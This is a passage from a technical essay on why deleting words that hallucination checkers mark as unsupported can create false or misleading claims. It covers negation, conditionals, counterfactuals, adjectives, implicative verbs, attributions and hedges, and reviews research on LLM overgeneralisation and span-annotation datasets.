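For these operators, deleting the operator is usually safer than deleting its restriction. "Only Jones is a sheep farmer" becomes "Jones is a sheep farmer", and "our first black president" becomes "our black president", which sounds odd but is still true. One exception is "You only have to take one tablet", which means that one tablet is enough. Without "only", it means that the tablet is compulsory.

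Superlatives also complicate the test for downward positions that uses words like "ever", because such words can appear in superlative phrases even though these are not strictly downward positions. Hoeksema collected 5,460 examples of "ever" and found that 16% were in superlative phrases such as "the best film I have ever seen". For "any", the figure was 0.7% of 8,278 examples. These collections are not random samples of English, but they show that the test's result can depend on the word used. Deletion may therefore be unsafe wherever "ever" sounds natural, whether or not the position is downward.

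### Exceptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "No professor except Mary came to the meeting", which normally conveys that Mary came. Deleting "except Mary" leaves "No professor came to the meeting", which extends the claim to Mary and contradicts the original sentence.

Suppose the claim is "No professor except Mary came to the meeting," and the minutes show that no other professor came but do not mention Mary. A checker would mark "except Mary" as unsupported. Deleting it would replace an unsupported claim that she came with an unsupported claim that she stayed away.

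"Unless" also introduces an exception. Deleting the whole exception from "The fine doubles unless the driver pays within 14 days" leaves "The fine doubles", which is false for drivers who pay on time. Deleting only "within 14 days" leaves "The fine doubles unless the driver pays". This follows from the original, because a driver who never pays has not paid within 14 days, but it could mislead readers into thinking that late payment avoids the increase. Yanaka and colleagues list "unless" with "if" among the downward operators. But if "unless" means "if not", the "not" adds a second reversal, which makes the position upward.

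### Conditionals

A conditional such as "If the patient drinks alcohol, the drug damages the liver" does not assert that the patient drinks or that the drug does any damage. Deleting the if-clause leaves "The drug damages the liver", which asserts the second part outright. Deleting only the word "if" leaves a sentence that asserts both parts.

Deleting a detail from the if-clause makes the condition easier to meet. "If a patient takes the drug with alcohol, she will feel sick" applies to patients who combine the two. Once "with alcohol" is deleted, the sentence applies to everyone who takes the drug. Details in the main clause are usually safe to delete, since "she will feel very sick" implies "she will feel sick".

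"Only if" combines two operators. "The patient will recover only if she takes the drug" means that she needs the drug to recover, but not that taking it will be enough. Deleting "only" leaves "The patient will recover if she takes the drug", which means that taking it will be enough and no longer that she needs it.

Whether an if-clause is safe to delete can depend on another word in the sentence. *Conditionals* (von Fintel, 2011) presents a theory from the work of David Lewis, Angelika Kratzer and Irene Heim, in which "if" only marks the restriction of another operator. In "If a patient misses a dose, the fever usually returns", that operator is "usually", which works like "most" and covers only cases of missed doses.

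If "always" replaces "usually", the if-clause is in a downward position, like a restriction after "every". With "sometimes", the if-clause is in an upward position, so deleting it is safe. "If a patient misses a dose, the fever sometimes returns" entails "The fever sometimes returns", as long as patients do miss doses. Under the theory, a conditional with no such word has a silent operator that works much like "always" or "must", so deleting its if-clause is unsafe.

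### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would happen in circumstances that are usually not actual, such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit". That claim can be true while "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. An article on counterfactuals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this well-known problem for antecedent strengthening, the principle that adding a detail to the if-clause keeps a true counterfactual true. The principle would hold if the if-clause were in a downward position.

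Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed an explanation in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They rank possible worlds by closeness to the actual world, which Lewis understood as similarity. In a simplified version of Lewis's theory, "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if C is true in all the closest worlds where A is true. In the closest worlds where I strike the match, there is oxygen in the room and the match lights. Worlds where I strike it without oxygen are further away, so they do not affect the shorter claim, but they determine whether the longer claim, which specifies that there is no oxygen, is true.

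On this view, a counterfactual's if-clause is non-monotone, so deleting words from it can make a true claim false or a false claim true. Sennet and Fisher (2025), in *Sobel-esque Sequences and Felicity Judgments in Philosophy of Language*, discuss whether Sophie would have seen a man called Pedro at a parade she did not attend. Suppose she would normally have had a clear view. Then the claim "if she had gone and been stuck behind a tall person, she would not have seen him" is true, but deleting "and been stuck behind a tall person" makes it false. In the match case, deleting "in a room without oxygen" turns a false claim into a true one.

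The theory also implies that deleting a detail B is safe when B would have been true if A were (A > B). The closest worlds where A is true are then also the closest worlds where both A and B are true, so the claim has the same truth value with or without B. For example, "with water" can be deleted from "If she had taken the tablet with water, she would have recovered" if she would have taken it with water anyway.

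Deleting one of two alternatives is normally safe in a downward position, but it can turn a true conditional into a false one. The encyclopedia describes an example from Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen about the Second World War. Suppose Spain preferred the Axis to the Allies and would never have joined both. Then it is true that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies or the Axis. Deleting "or the Axis" leaves the false claim that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies.

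Some semanticists still defend antecedent strengthening. One reason is that it often sounds right. From "If the switch were up, the light would be on", it seems to follow that the light would be on if the switch were up and painted red. Another reason is that "ever" and "any" sound natural in these if-clauses, as in "If Ann had ever seen any movies, she would have eaten popcorn".

The order of the sentences provides further evidence. It sounds fine to say that Sophie would have seen Pedro if she had gone to the parade, and then that she wouldn't have if she had gone and been stuck behind a tall person. Heim noticed that such pairs sound wrong in the reverse order. Someone who has just raised the possibility of Sophie getting stuck behind a tall person can't easily add, "But if Sophie had gone to the parade, she would have seen Pedro."

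Von Fintel's 2001 theory explains this with a "modal horizon", the set of possible worlds that are relevant at a given point in a conversation. As Sennet and Fisher describe it, interpreting a counterfactual takes two steps:

1. If no world in the horizon makes the if-clause true, the horizon expands just far enough to include the closest worlds that do.
2. The counterfactual is true if its main clause is true in every world in the horizon where the if-clause is true.

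Mentioning the tall person adds worlds to the horizon where Sophie goes to the parade and does not see Pedro. They stay there, so a later claim that she would have seen him if she had gone is false. In the original order, the first sentence is true because the horizon does not yet include those worlds. Antecedent strengthening seems to fail only because the context changes between the sentences.

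If the horizon stays fixed, the if-clause is in a downward position, and deleting a detail from it cannot repair an unsupported claim. But the deleted words may have expanded the horizon. Without "in a room without oxygen", the match claim no longer brings in worlds without oxygen, so it can become true on von Fintel's theory, as it can on Lewis's.

Lewis's and von Fintel's theories can differ on whether the remainder is true when it is part of a longer answer. If an earlier sentence raises the possibility of striking the match in a room without oxygen, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is false on von Fintel's theory but can still be true on Lewis's. A verifier that checks the remainder without the earlier sentence would miss this difference.

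Sennet and Fisher defend Lewis's theory. They adopt Sarah Moss's explanation of the reversed pairs, that it is irresponsible to assert something that conflicts with a possibility one has just raised and cannot rule out. The same oddness appears without conditionals. If someone says that a ski lift has been closed a lot this week because of wind, it is strange for them to add that they are going to have a good time skiing from it today. The second statement may still be true, so the oddness of a reversed pair does not show that its second sentence is false.

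Moss's explanation also has a gap, since it does not specify when a sentence makes a possibility relevant. But the other evidence for a downward position is weak too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "ever" and "any" also appear with superlatives and after "most", where the positions are not downward. It also describes a problem about probability. If nobody flips a fair coin, the chance that it would have landed heads if flipped seems to be 50%, but a theory that requires heads in every relevant world seems to make that chance zero. The debate continues, but neither theory allows an editor to assume that a shortened counterfactual follows from the original.

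### Operators beyond the usual list

A system could look for "no", "every", "if" and the other words above before deleting anything, but many other expressions have the same effect. "We know the epidemic spread quickly" entails "We know the epidemic spread", but "We doubt the epidemic spread quickly" does not entail "We doubt the epidemic spread", because the doubt may concern only the speed. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and Ducott (2009) used this example in *Without a 'doubt'?* to introduce a method for finding downward operators automatically. Earlier programs relied on short handmade lists, and MacCartney and Manning's NatLog used only about a dozen operators.

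The method uses expressions like "ever" as clues to downward positions. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues chose 20 such expressions, including "any", "at all" and "lift a finger", and searched for them in almost 1.8 million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1987–89. They looked at the words to the left of each expression, back to the nearest comma or semicolon. They then removed passages that contained any of ten well-known operators, such as "not" and "every", which left 30,889. A word scored highly if it was more common in these passages than in the newspaper as a whole.

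Some words scored highly because of the words around them. "Vigorously", for example, often appears with "deny". To correct for this, the researchers divided one point among the words in each passage in proportion to their first scores. Words that usually appeared beside higher-scoring words therefore dropped in the ranking, and "vigorously" fell from 48th place to 126th.

Two of the researchers then judged the top 150 results, mixed with about 70 related words that the method had not selected. They classified all of the first 60 results as downward operators or as superlatives, comparatives or conditionals. The top 150 included 90 downward operators in the narrow sense, which were forms of 55 different words. They included "deny", "prohibit", "postpone", "unaware of" and "essential for".

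Deleting a detail after a word like "denied" or "prohibited" can create a false claim, just as it can after "not". "The witness denied meeting him in Paris" becomes "The witness denied meeting him", although the witness may have admitted to meeting him in Rome. "The regulator prohibited sales to minors" becomes "The regulator prohibited sales".

The 90 operators appeared in 6% of the newspaper's sentences, excluding common words such as "no", "not" and "every". Many of these sentences have no detail that a checker would mark, so the figure does not show that 6% of deletions would cause errors. The researchers judged their own results, though they included the unselected words to reduce bias. They placed 46% of those words in one of the same categories, which suggests many more operators remain to be found.

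Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues could not measure how many downward operators their method missed, because no complete list exists. A list of single words would not be enough, since "innocent of" is a downward operator but "innocent" alone is not. A man who is innocent of armed robbery may still be guilty of robbery, so deleting "armed" from the claim could make it false.

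## Adjectives, verbs, attributions and hedges that cannot be dropped

Deleting "armed" is unsafe in "innocent of armed robbery" but safe in "The police arrested an armed robber". Deleting "alleged" from "The police arrested an alleged robber" is unsafe even though the sentence contains no negation, quantifier or conditional, because an alleged robber may not be a robber. Deleting verbs such as "refused to", attributions such as "the minister said that" or hedges such as "may" is also unsafe, because the shortened sentence makes a claim that the original did not.

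### Adjectives that do not narrow the noun

Most adjectives narrow a noun, as "red" does in "red car". Others, which linguists call privative, make the noun no longer apply, so a former senator is not a senator. Adjectives like "alleged" leave open whether the noun applies. A few widen the noun. *Most "Babies" Are "Little" and Most "Problems" Are "Huge"* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016) gives the example of "possible". Every actual solution is a possible solution, but many possible solutions never become actual ones.

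Each kind of adjective produces a different relation between a claim and its remainder, and the relation determines when a deletion can help:

| Effect of the adjective | Example | Relation of claim to remainder | When deletion can turn an unsupported claim into a supported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows the noun | red car | Forward entailment | If the source leaves the claim open or contradicts it |
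| Excludes the noun | former senator | Alternation | Only if the source contradicts the claim |
| Leaves the noun open | alleged robber | Independence | If the source leaves the claim open or contradicts it |
| Widens the noun | possible solution | Reverse entailment | Never |

Suppose a model writes, "Smith is a former senator." If the source lists Smith among the current senators, deleting "former" corrects the claim. If the source mentions only a vote that Smith cast as a senator in 2015, Smith may or may not still be in office, and deleting "former" replaces one unsupported claim with another.

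The table applies to simple affirmative sentences. After "no", deleting a widening adjective such as "possible" is safe, because "There is no possible solution" entails "There is no solution". Deleting "former" is still unsafe, because "No former senator attended" leaves open whether a current senator did.

Deleting a noun but keeping its adjective can also create a false claim. A short basketball player may be taller than most people, so "Jo is a short basketball player" does not entail "Jo is short".

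### What people infer when an adjective disappears

In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives* (2016), Pavlick and Callison-Burch tested whether people's judgements match this theory. They used 60 adjectives that supposedly do not narrow their nouns, taken from *A Dictionary of Nonsubsective Adjectives* (Nayak, Kowarsky and colleagues, 2014). For each adjective, they took ten news sentences, each with a different noun, and deleted the adjective. Five crowd workers judged how likely it was that the shortened sentence followed from the original, and vice versa. As a control, they used 100 randomly chosen adjective–noun pairs, most of which had ordinary adjectives.

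When an adjective like "alleged" was removed, the workers judged that the shortened sentence followed from the original in 80% of cases, compared with 96% for the control group. In theory, a sentence shortened by removing such an adjective should not follow. Pavlick and Callison-Burch suggest that the adjective often has little bearing on the main point. For example, an expected surge in unemployment is not yet a surge, but a plan to deal with an expected surge is still a plan to deal with a surge.

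The 80% figure overstates how safe deletion is. The workers judged what a typical reader would probably conclude, not what strictly follows. The list also includes "historic", "faulty" and "unsuccessful", although a historic victory is a victory and a faulty brake is a brake. Some accepted deletions could create legal risk for a newspaper. One sentence reported an investigation into a man's "alleged role", and without "alleged" it suggests that he had a role.

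Even with privative adjectives such as "mock", the workers often accepted the deletion. They agreed that someone who took part in a mock debate, which still contains arguments, took part in a debate. They did not agree that a prisoner who went through a mock execution, which doesn't kill the prisoner, was executed. They also rejected deleting "counterfeit" from a claim that pharmacists "denied selling counterfeit medicine". But deleting "expensive" from the same place would have failed too, because removing either adjective after "denied" turns a denial about one kind of medicine into a denial about all medicine.

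People accepted that a fake ID is an ID, but they also took a plain mention of an ID to mean that it was not fake. Pavlick and Callison-Burch suggest that readers assume an ID is genuine because speakers are expected to mention it if an ID is fake. Deleting "fake" is therefore risky even where people accept the deletion. If an editor shortens "He showed the guard a fake ID" to "He showed the guard an ID", a reader who sees only the shorter sentence will probably believe that the ID was genuine.

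In the study that discusses "possible", Pavlick and Callison-Burch inserted adjectives into sentences from news, image captions, online debates and fiction. Three workers judged each pair of sentences, with and without the adjective, and 5,560 pairs remained after the researchers removed unclear cases. In image captions, most adjectives narrowed the noun. In online debates, 36% added nothing because the noun already implied them in context, as "deadly" does when added to "The attack killed at least 12 civilians".

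Deleting such an adjective is harmless but leaves the unsupported content in place. If a source does not establish that anyone died, "The deadly attack killed at least 12 civilians" is just as unsupported without "deadly". The researchers also skipped sentences with obvious downward operators such as "not" and "every", where an apparently redundant adjective can matter. For example, "Parliament did not pass the entire bill" leaves open that it passed part of the bill, while "Parliament did not pass the bill" suggests that it passed none of it.

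The same adjective can have different effects with different nouns, so a fixed list of adjectives that are safe to drop would not solve the problem. People readily infer "little baby" from "baby", but having little control is nearly the opposite of having control. In about 5% of pairs, the workers thought that the longer sentence implied the shorter one but that the shorter one ruled out the longer. In one of these pairs, President Bush travelled to Michigan to speak about "the Japanese economy". Without "Japanese", readers assume he spoke about the American economy.

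### Verbs such as "managed to" and "refused to"

Verbs that imply that the action they introduce did or did not happen, such as "manage to", are called implicative. Factive verbs, such as "admit that", presuppose that what follows is true. In 2006, Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen classified such verbs by what they imply in affirmative and negated sentences. In each kind of sentence, the verb can imply that the action happened, that it did not, or neither, which gives nine combinations.

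MacCartney and Manning worked out which logical relation holds between the original sentence and what remains after deleting each kind of verb. The last two columns of the table use their classification to show what follows about the truth of the remaining sentence. In the negated version, "not" stays when the verb is deleted, so "He did not manage to escape" becomes "He did not escape".

| Claim | Remainder | Relation | Remainder if the claim is true | Remainder of the negated claim, if that is true |
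|---|---|---|---|---|
| He managed to escape. | He escaped. | Equivalence | True | True |
| He was forced to sell. | He sold. | Forward entailment | True | Open |
| He was permitted to live. | He lived. | Reverse entailment | Open | True |
| He forgot to pay. | He paid. | Negation | False | False |
| He refused to fight. | He fought. | Alternation | False | Open |
| He hesitated to ask. | He asked. | Cover | Open | False |
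| He admitted that he knew. | He knew. | Forward entailment | True | False |
| He pretended he was sick. | He was sick. | Alternation | False | True |
| He wanted to fly. | He flew. | Independence | Open | Open |

Only "managed to" is safe to delete from both versions. The entries for "permitted to" and "pretended" are debatable, the latter because a man who really was sick did not pretend to be.

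A checker could easily prompt one of the worst deletions in the table. Suppose a company's accounts show that it never paid a fine but don't give a reason, and a model writes, "The company refused to pay the fine." A checker would mark "refused to" as unsupported. Deleting those words and adjusting the verb leaves "The company paid the fine", which the accounts contradict. An editor has to replace "refused to pay" with "did not pay".

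Removing a factive verb such as "admit" from a negated sentence can cause the same error. If a source shows that a manager knew about a leak but does not mention any admission, shortening "The manager admitted that she knew" to "The manager knew" leaves a supported claim. But removing the admission from "The manager did not admit that she knew" leaves "The manager did not know", which the source contradicts.

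Verbs of thinking and wanting also affect the words that follow them. MacCartney and Manning treat these positions as non-monotone. Someone can think that dancing the tango is fun without thinking that dancing in general is fun, or think that dancing in general is fun without thinking that the tango is.

### Attributions

"The minister said that unemployment fell" can be true whether or not unemployment fell. Deleting "The minister said that" replaces a claim about a speech with a claim about the economy, which needs its own evidence. A table of official statistics that does not mention the minister may support only the shorter claim.

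A source may only report what someone said. Suppose a news article quotes the opposition leader as saying that unemployment fell, and a model attributes the remark to the minister. A checker would correctly mark "The minister said that" as unsupported, but deleting those words leaves "Unemployment fell", which the article does not confirm. The correct edit is to replace "the minister" with "the opposition leader".

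Deleting an attribution with "denied" is worse. "The minister denied that unemployment rose" becomes "Unemployment rose", the very statement that the minister rejected.

Scientific writing often attributes a finding to a study, as in "This study suggests that the treatment is effective". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked people how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who answered, 64% chose the version with "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare statement "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement in 52% of its responses. Several people explained that a single study does not establish a general fact. Cutting "this study suggests that" as filler therefore removes a qualification that most of these people wanted.

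### Hedges, approximations and limits

A hedge makes a statement less certain, as "may" does in "The drug may cause seizures." Deleting "may" makes the claim stronger, because "The drug causes seizures" implies that the drug may cause them, but not the reverse. The deletion therefore cannot repair an unsupported claim.

Deleting "about" from "about 200 patients" makes the claim stronger and can make it false. If there were 196 patients, "about 200 patients" is true, but "200 patients", read as an exact figure, is not. Deleting "nearly" or "more than" from a true claim always makes it false, because "nearly 200" and "more than 200" both exclude exactly 200.

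The effect of deleting "in mice" depends on the tense. "The drug shrank tumours in mice" entails "The drug shrank tumours", though the shorter sentence can mislead because readers may assume that the patients were human. "The drug shrinks tumours in mice" does not entail "The drug shrinks tumours", which is a general claim that naturally includes people. Changing only "shrank" to "shrinks" therefore broadens a claim.

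Peters and colleagues measured how such changes affect readers. They wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated how widely each conclusion applied, from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected 100 sets of responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

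Across all groups, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the general statements on the five-point scale, and the hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. So removing a hedge makes a finding seem both more certain and more widely applicable. The differences are modest, and psychologists reacted to the wording more strongly than laypeople did. Both models rated the general statements as more widely applicable than laypeople did.

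### How often language models drop such words

The best-known evidence comes from summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a general statement without a quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective";
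- a result in the present tense instead of the past;
- a recommendation, such as "doctors should prescribe this treatment".

The researchers counted an overgeneralisation when a summary contained a broad conclusion and the original had none. Of 100 medical abstracts, 80 had no broad conclusion. The table shows how many of those 80 had one added in the summary, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

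| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

The models rarely made the opposite change. With the simple request, each removed the broad conclusions from two to five of the 20 abstracts that had them. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for most models, and across the whole study it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by three GPT and DeepSeek models as in summaries by medical experts.

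These figures measure summarising, in which models write new text and can add words as well as drop them. In one example, the original reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, which deletion alone could do, but it also called the drug "safe", which required adding a word. Recommendations with "should" are usually additions too. The figures show that models often drop limits on a claim when they rewrite it, but not how often a system that only deletes words would do so.

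In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study detects departures from cautious wording without showing that they are exaggerations. Abstracts are unusually restrained, and scientists generalise much more freely in the discussion sections of their papers. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. The objection matters less for fact-checking, because a reasonable inference that goes beyond the source is still unsupported. The comparison with full articles also answers part of the objection, since the odds of a broad conclusion were more than six times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles.

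Grawitch also gave the study's own article to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overgeneralisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this test on one article anecdotal, but newer models may well behave differently from those Peters and Chin-Yee tested in 2024 and early 2025.

Research on single sentences comes closer to the edits a fact-checking system makes. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They then used another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge which version sounded more certain. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible cause of extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase presented it as the actual cause.

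Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. The error can also build up with repeated paraphrasing. A Claude 4.5 model made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. These figures are rough, because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, but GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual did.

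The two studies differ on how to prevent the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, where a model's output is more random. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word, which is nearly the same as temperature 0, changed certainty more often. Their instructions to preserve certainty helped somewhat, while Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy backfired. The studies used different models and measured different changes, so a setting that preserves the scope of a claim may not preserve its hedges.

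Whether a hedge survives shortening may also depend on its style. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal hedges became slightly more common. A test that counted only formal words such as "may" and "suggests" would have missed the loss.

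## How checkers mark the unsupported words

Editors that delete unsupported words usually rely on a checker to find them. The checker takes a claim and a source and returns the positions of the unsupported words in the claim. For "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure", it might return characters 12 to 29, which are the words "on the higher dose". Researchers call these stretches of text hallucination spans, because they usually call content that a source does not support a "hallucination".

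### From claim and source to marked words

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe a checker that had the best average rank in Mu-SHROOM, a competition covering 14 languages. It works in three steps:

1. A search service looks up the question, or the claims in the answer, and the results serve as the source.
2. A language model compares the answer with this source and identifies what the source does not back up.
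3. A program or a model converts these findings into positions in the answer.

The researchers tried several versions of the last two steps and scored them by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters that both the system and the human annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. The system scored 0.56 in English when the model copied out the unsupported text and a program searched for it in the answer. It scored 0.53 when a reasoning model corrected the answer with as few changes as possible and the program marked every word the model had deleted or replaced. A version that split the answer into facts and checked each one separately scored only 0.22. It found false facts reasonably well but was very unreliable at tracing them back to words.

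The correction method marks only words that the correction deletes or replaces, so it misses errors that are fixed by adding words. Suppose a source establishes only that no patient on the higher dose had a seizure, and a model writes, "No patient had a seizure." The smallest correction inserts "on the higher dose", and the program marks nothing. A bad deletion creates this kind of error, so running the same checker again on the edited sentence might not reveal it.

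*ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the tracing problem by building up each fact in small steps. In the paper's example, the source describes enoki as a mushroom cultivated in China, but the answer has "northern China". The system first checks "cultivated in China", which passes, and then "cultivated in northern China", which fails, so it marks only the added word, "northern". Deleting "northern" leaves the shorter fact, which the verifier has already checked.

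This works because removing "northern" weakens the claim. After "no", removing a word makes the claim stronger, so the source may not support the shorter version even when it supports the full sentence. A system that checked "No patient had a seizure" as an intermediate step could then mark words as unsupported in a claim that the source fully supports.

### What annotators look for

For *WICE*, Kamoi and colleagues asked crowd workers which words of each sub-claim the cited web article did not support. In the development set, 18% of the sub-claims had only partial support, and the workers marked about a quarter of the words in those sub-claims. The question assumes that particular words lack support. In the seizure claim, workers would probably mark "on the higher dose", even though the whole statement about that group is unsupported.

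*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had annotators mark every span containing unsupported information in 17,790 answers that six language models had written from supplied passages, news articles or business records. They also classified each span as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. They found 14,289 spans, and 43% of the answers had at least one. Baseless information was much more common than conflict. Some of the baseless information may be true, and a separate label identifies those cases.

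In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy but gives 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for pictures. A model's response included advice to have an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked that whole phrase. Deleting only "for the best pictures" would have left advice that the passage supports, so the annotators marked more words than needed to be deleted.

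Some models made another kind of error with the business records by treating a blank field as "no". For example, a model might write that a restaurant does not take reservations when the reservations field is blank. Niu and colleagues label these cases as unsupported. Deleting "not" from such a sentence gives the opposite claim, which is also unsupported.

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mu-SHROOM data, which consists of 38 language models' answers to factual questions. Annotators compared each answer with Wikipedia and highlighted the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make it correct. Apart from the plural endings, the smallest good edit to the seizure claim replaces "no" with "at most two", so an annotator with this edit in mind would highlight "no". But the guidelines also encourage annotators to focus on content words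 instead of function words, and "no" is a function word. An annotator who follows this advice will highlight "on the higher dose", which is the wrong phrase to delete.

The guidelines for *SHROOM*, an earlier competition described in *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), go further and define hallucinations for annotators as cases where the output is "more specific than it should be". That definition fits the version of the seizure claim with "some patients", but not "No patient had a seizure", which is unsupported because it is too general.

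### Trying every deletion

*MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) defines unsupported words more directly, by the effect of deleting them. It instructs a language model to select the smallest spans that, "when removed, completely eliminate the hallucination", without removing valid information. Three other models then vote on each span. The system came first in Arabic and Basque, so the instruction can work well on typical errors such as wrong names and dates.

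The seizure claim is short enough to test this definition by hand. Its nine words contain 45 spans, but deleting most of them leaves something ungrammatical, such as "No patient dose had a seizure". The table shows the deletion of the whole claim and the deletions that leave a clear sentence, with "a" added where "no" was deleted. As before, the source reports that two of the 200 patients had seizures but not which dose they took.

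| Words deleted | Remainder | Does the source support it? | Relation to the original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on the higher dose" | No patient had a seizure. | No, it contradicts it | Stronger than the original |
| "no" | A patient on the higher dose had a seizure. | No, it leaves it open | Exact opposite of the original |
| "no" and "on the higher dose" | A patient had a seizure. | Yes | Follows from the exact opposite |
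| Everything | None | Nothing left to support | Nothing left to compare |

Deleting "higher" alone leaves "No patient on the dose had a seizure", which is unclear because the trial had two doses.

The only partial deletion that leaves a supported sentence removes both "no" and "on the higher dose", which turns a denial into an affirmation. The result, "A patient had a seizure", does not strictly contradict the original, since both are true if the two patients took the lower dose. But it follows from the negation of the model's claim rather than from the claim itself. A reader who wanted to know whether the higher dose was safe would learn only that someone in the trial had a seizure.

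A program that tries deletions until a verifier accepts the result would keep this sentence instead of deleting the whole claim. The verifier would correctly accept it, because the source supports it. The program would detect the fault only if it also checked whether the original claim entails what remains. None of the three partial deletions passes that check, so the only safe option is to delete the whole claim.

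Hikal and colleagues do not say what eliminating a hallucination means. If it means removing the unsupported detail about the dose, deleting "on the higher dose" is enough but leaves a sentence that the source contradicts. It could also mean leaving only supported text, in which case the best deletion that keeps part of the sentence reverses the claim.

### When the smallest span is not unique

Even when every deletion is safe, there may be no single smallest span to delete. Suppose there were only two seizures, and the source reports that a young patient recovered from one and an older patient died from the other. A model writes, "A young patient had a fatal seizure." Deleting "young" leaves "A patient had a fatal seizure", and deleting "fatal" leaves "A young patient had a seizure". Both words have five letters, so neither span is smaller, and the source supports both of the resulting sentences,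 which also follow from the original.

The instruction to find the smallest span doesn't favour either "young" or "fatal". Yet an annotator who marks "young" and one who marks "fatal" have an IoU of zero. In Mu-SHROOM, the final annotation includes only characters that more than half of the annotators marked. If annotators split evenly between these two words, the final annotation would include neither, and a false claim would count as having no error.

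### Questions in place of marked words

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, mark relations between words instead of the words themselves. They start from a theory that represents a sentence as a description of an event. In simplified form, "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes:

∃e (buying(e) ∧ agent(e, Mary) ∧ theme(e, book) ∧ time(e, yesterday))

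This formula means that there was a buying event, that Mary was the buyer, that the thing bought was a book, and that the event happened yesterday. Removing any one of these conditions leaves a weaker statement. The formula for "Mary did not buy a book yesterday" has a negation sign in front of all the conditions, so removing the time condition leaves a stronger statement, "Mary did not buy a book".

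The *QASemConsistency* method turns each relation into a question and answer, such as "When did someone buy something? Yesterday". Annotators or models then judge whether the source supports each pair. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns the researchers examined, the source supported some pairs but not others.

One news article reports that a man with measles died and that a post-mortem could not establish whether measles was the main cause. A summary of the article states that he died of measles and that the post-mortem "failed to establish how he got the illness". In an earlier dataset, annotators had marked only the words "how he got the illness". Cattan and colleagues also find that the stated cause of death is unsupported. The article supports the question-answer pair "Who died? A man" but not "How someone died? From measles".

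The method also keeps negation inside the question. The unsupported pair about the post-mortem is "What didn't something establish? How he got the illness". Rejecting this pair does not suggest that the post-mortem did establish how he got the illness. The seizure claim would probably produce "Who had something? No patient on the higher dose", which keeps "no" together with "patient on the higher dose".

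But dropping an unsupported pair can still mislead readers. Suppose a source reports that a patient had a seizure on Friday and does not mention Monday. The claim "The patient did not have a seizure on Monday" would give one pair about who did not have something and another about when. Dropping the pair about Monday could suggest that the patient had no seizure at all.

### How well annotators and detectors agree

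The datasets measure agreement in different ways, so the figures below are not directly comparable. Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa are both 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Dataset | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *WICE*, Kamoi and colleagues | Labels for whole sub-claims, not marked words | Alpha 0.62 |
| RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues | Two annotators per answer | 91.8% for answers, 78.8% for spans |
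| Mu-SHROOM, Vázquez and colleagues | Marked characters | IoU from 0.49 (English) to 0.87 (Italian) |
| EnokiQA, Rykov and colleagues | Marked characters in 100 long answers | Kappa 0.58 |

Mu-SHROOM's English figure is low partly because it had more annotators, and each extra person can mark characters that nobody else marked. The task is also hard. When Huang and colleagues annotated the English development questions themselves, their average IoU with the official spans was only 0.43, while their best system reached 0.57. They suggest that they may have used different reference texts from the official annotators and interpreted the task differently. So a system that matches the official spans better than people do is not necessarily better at finding errors.

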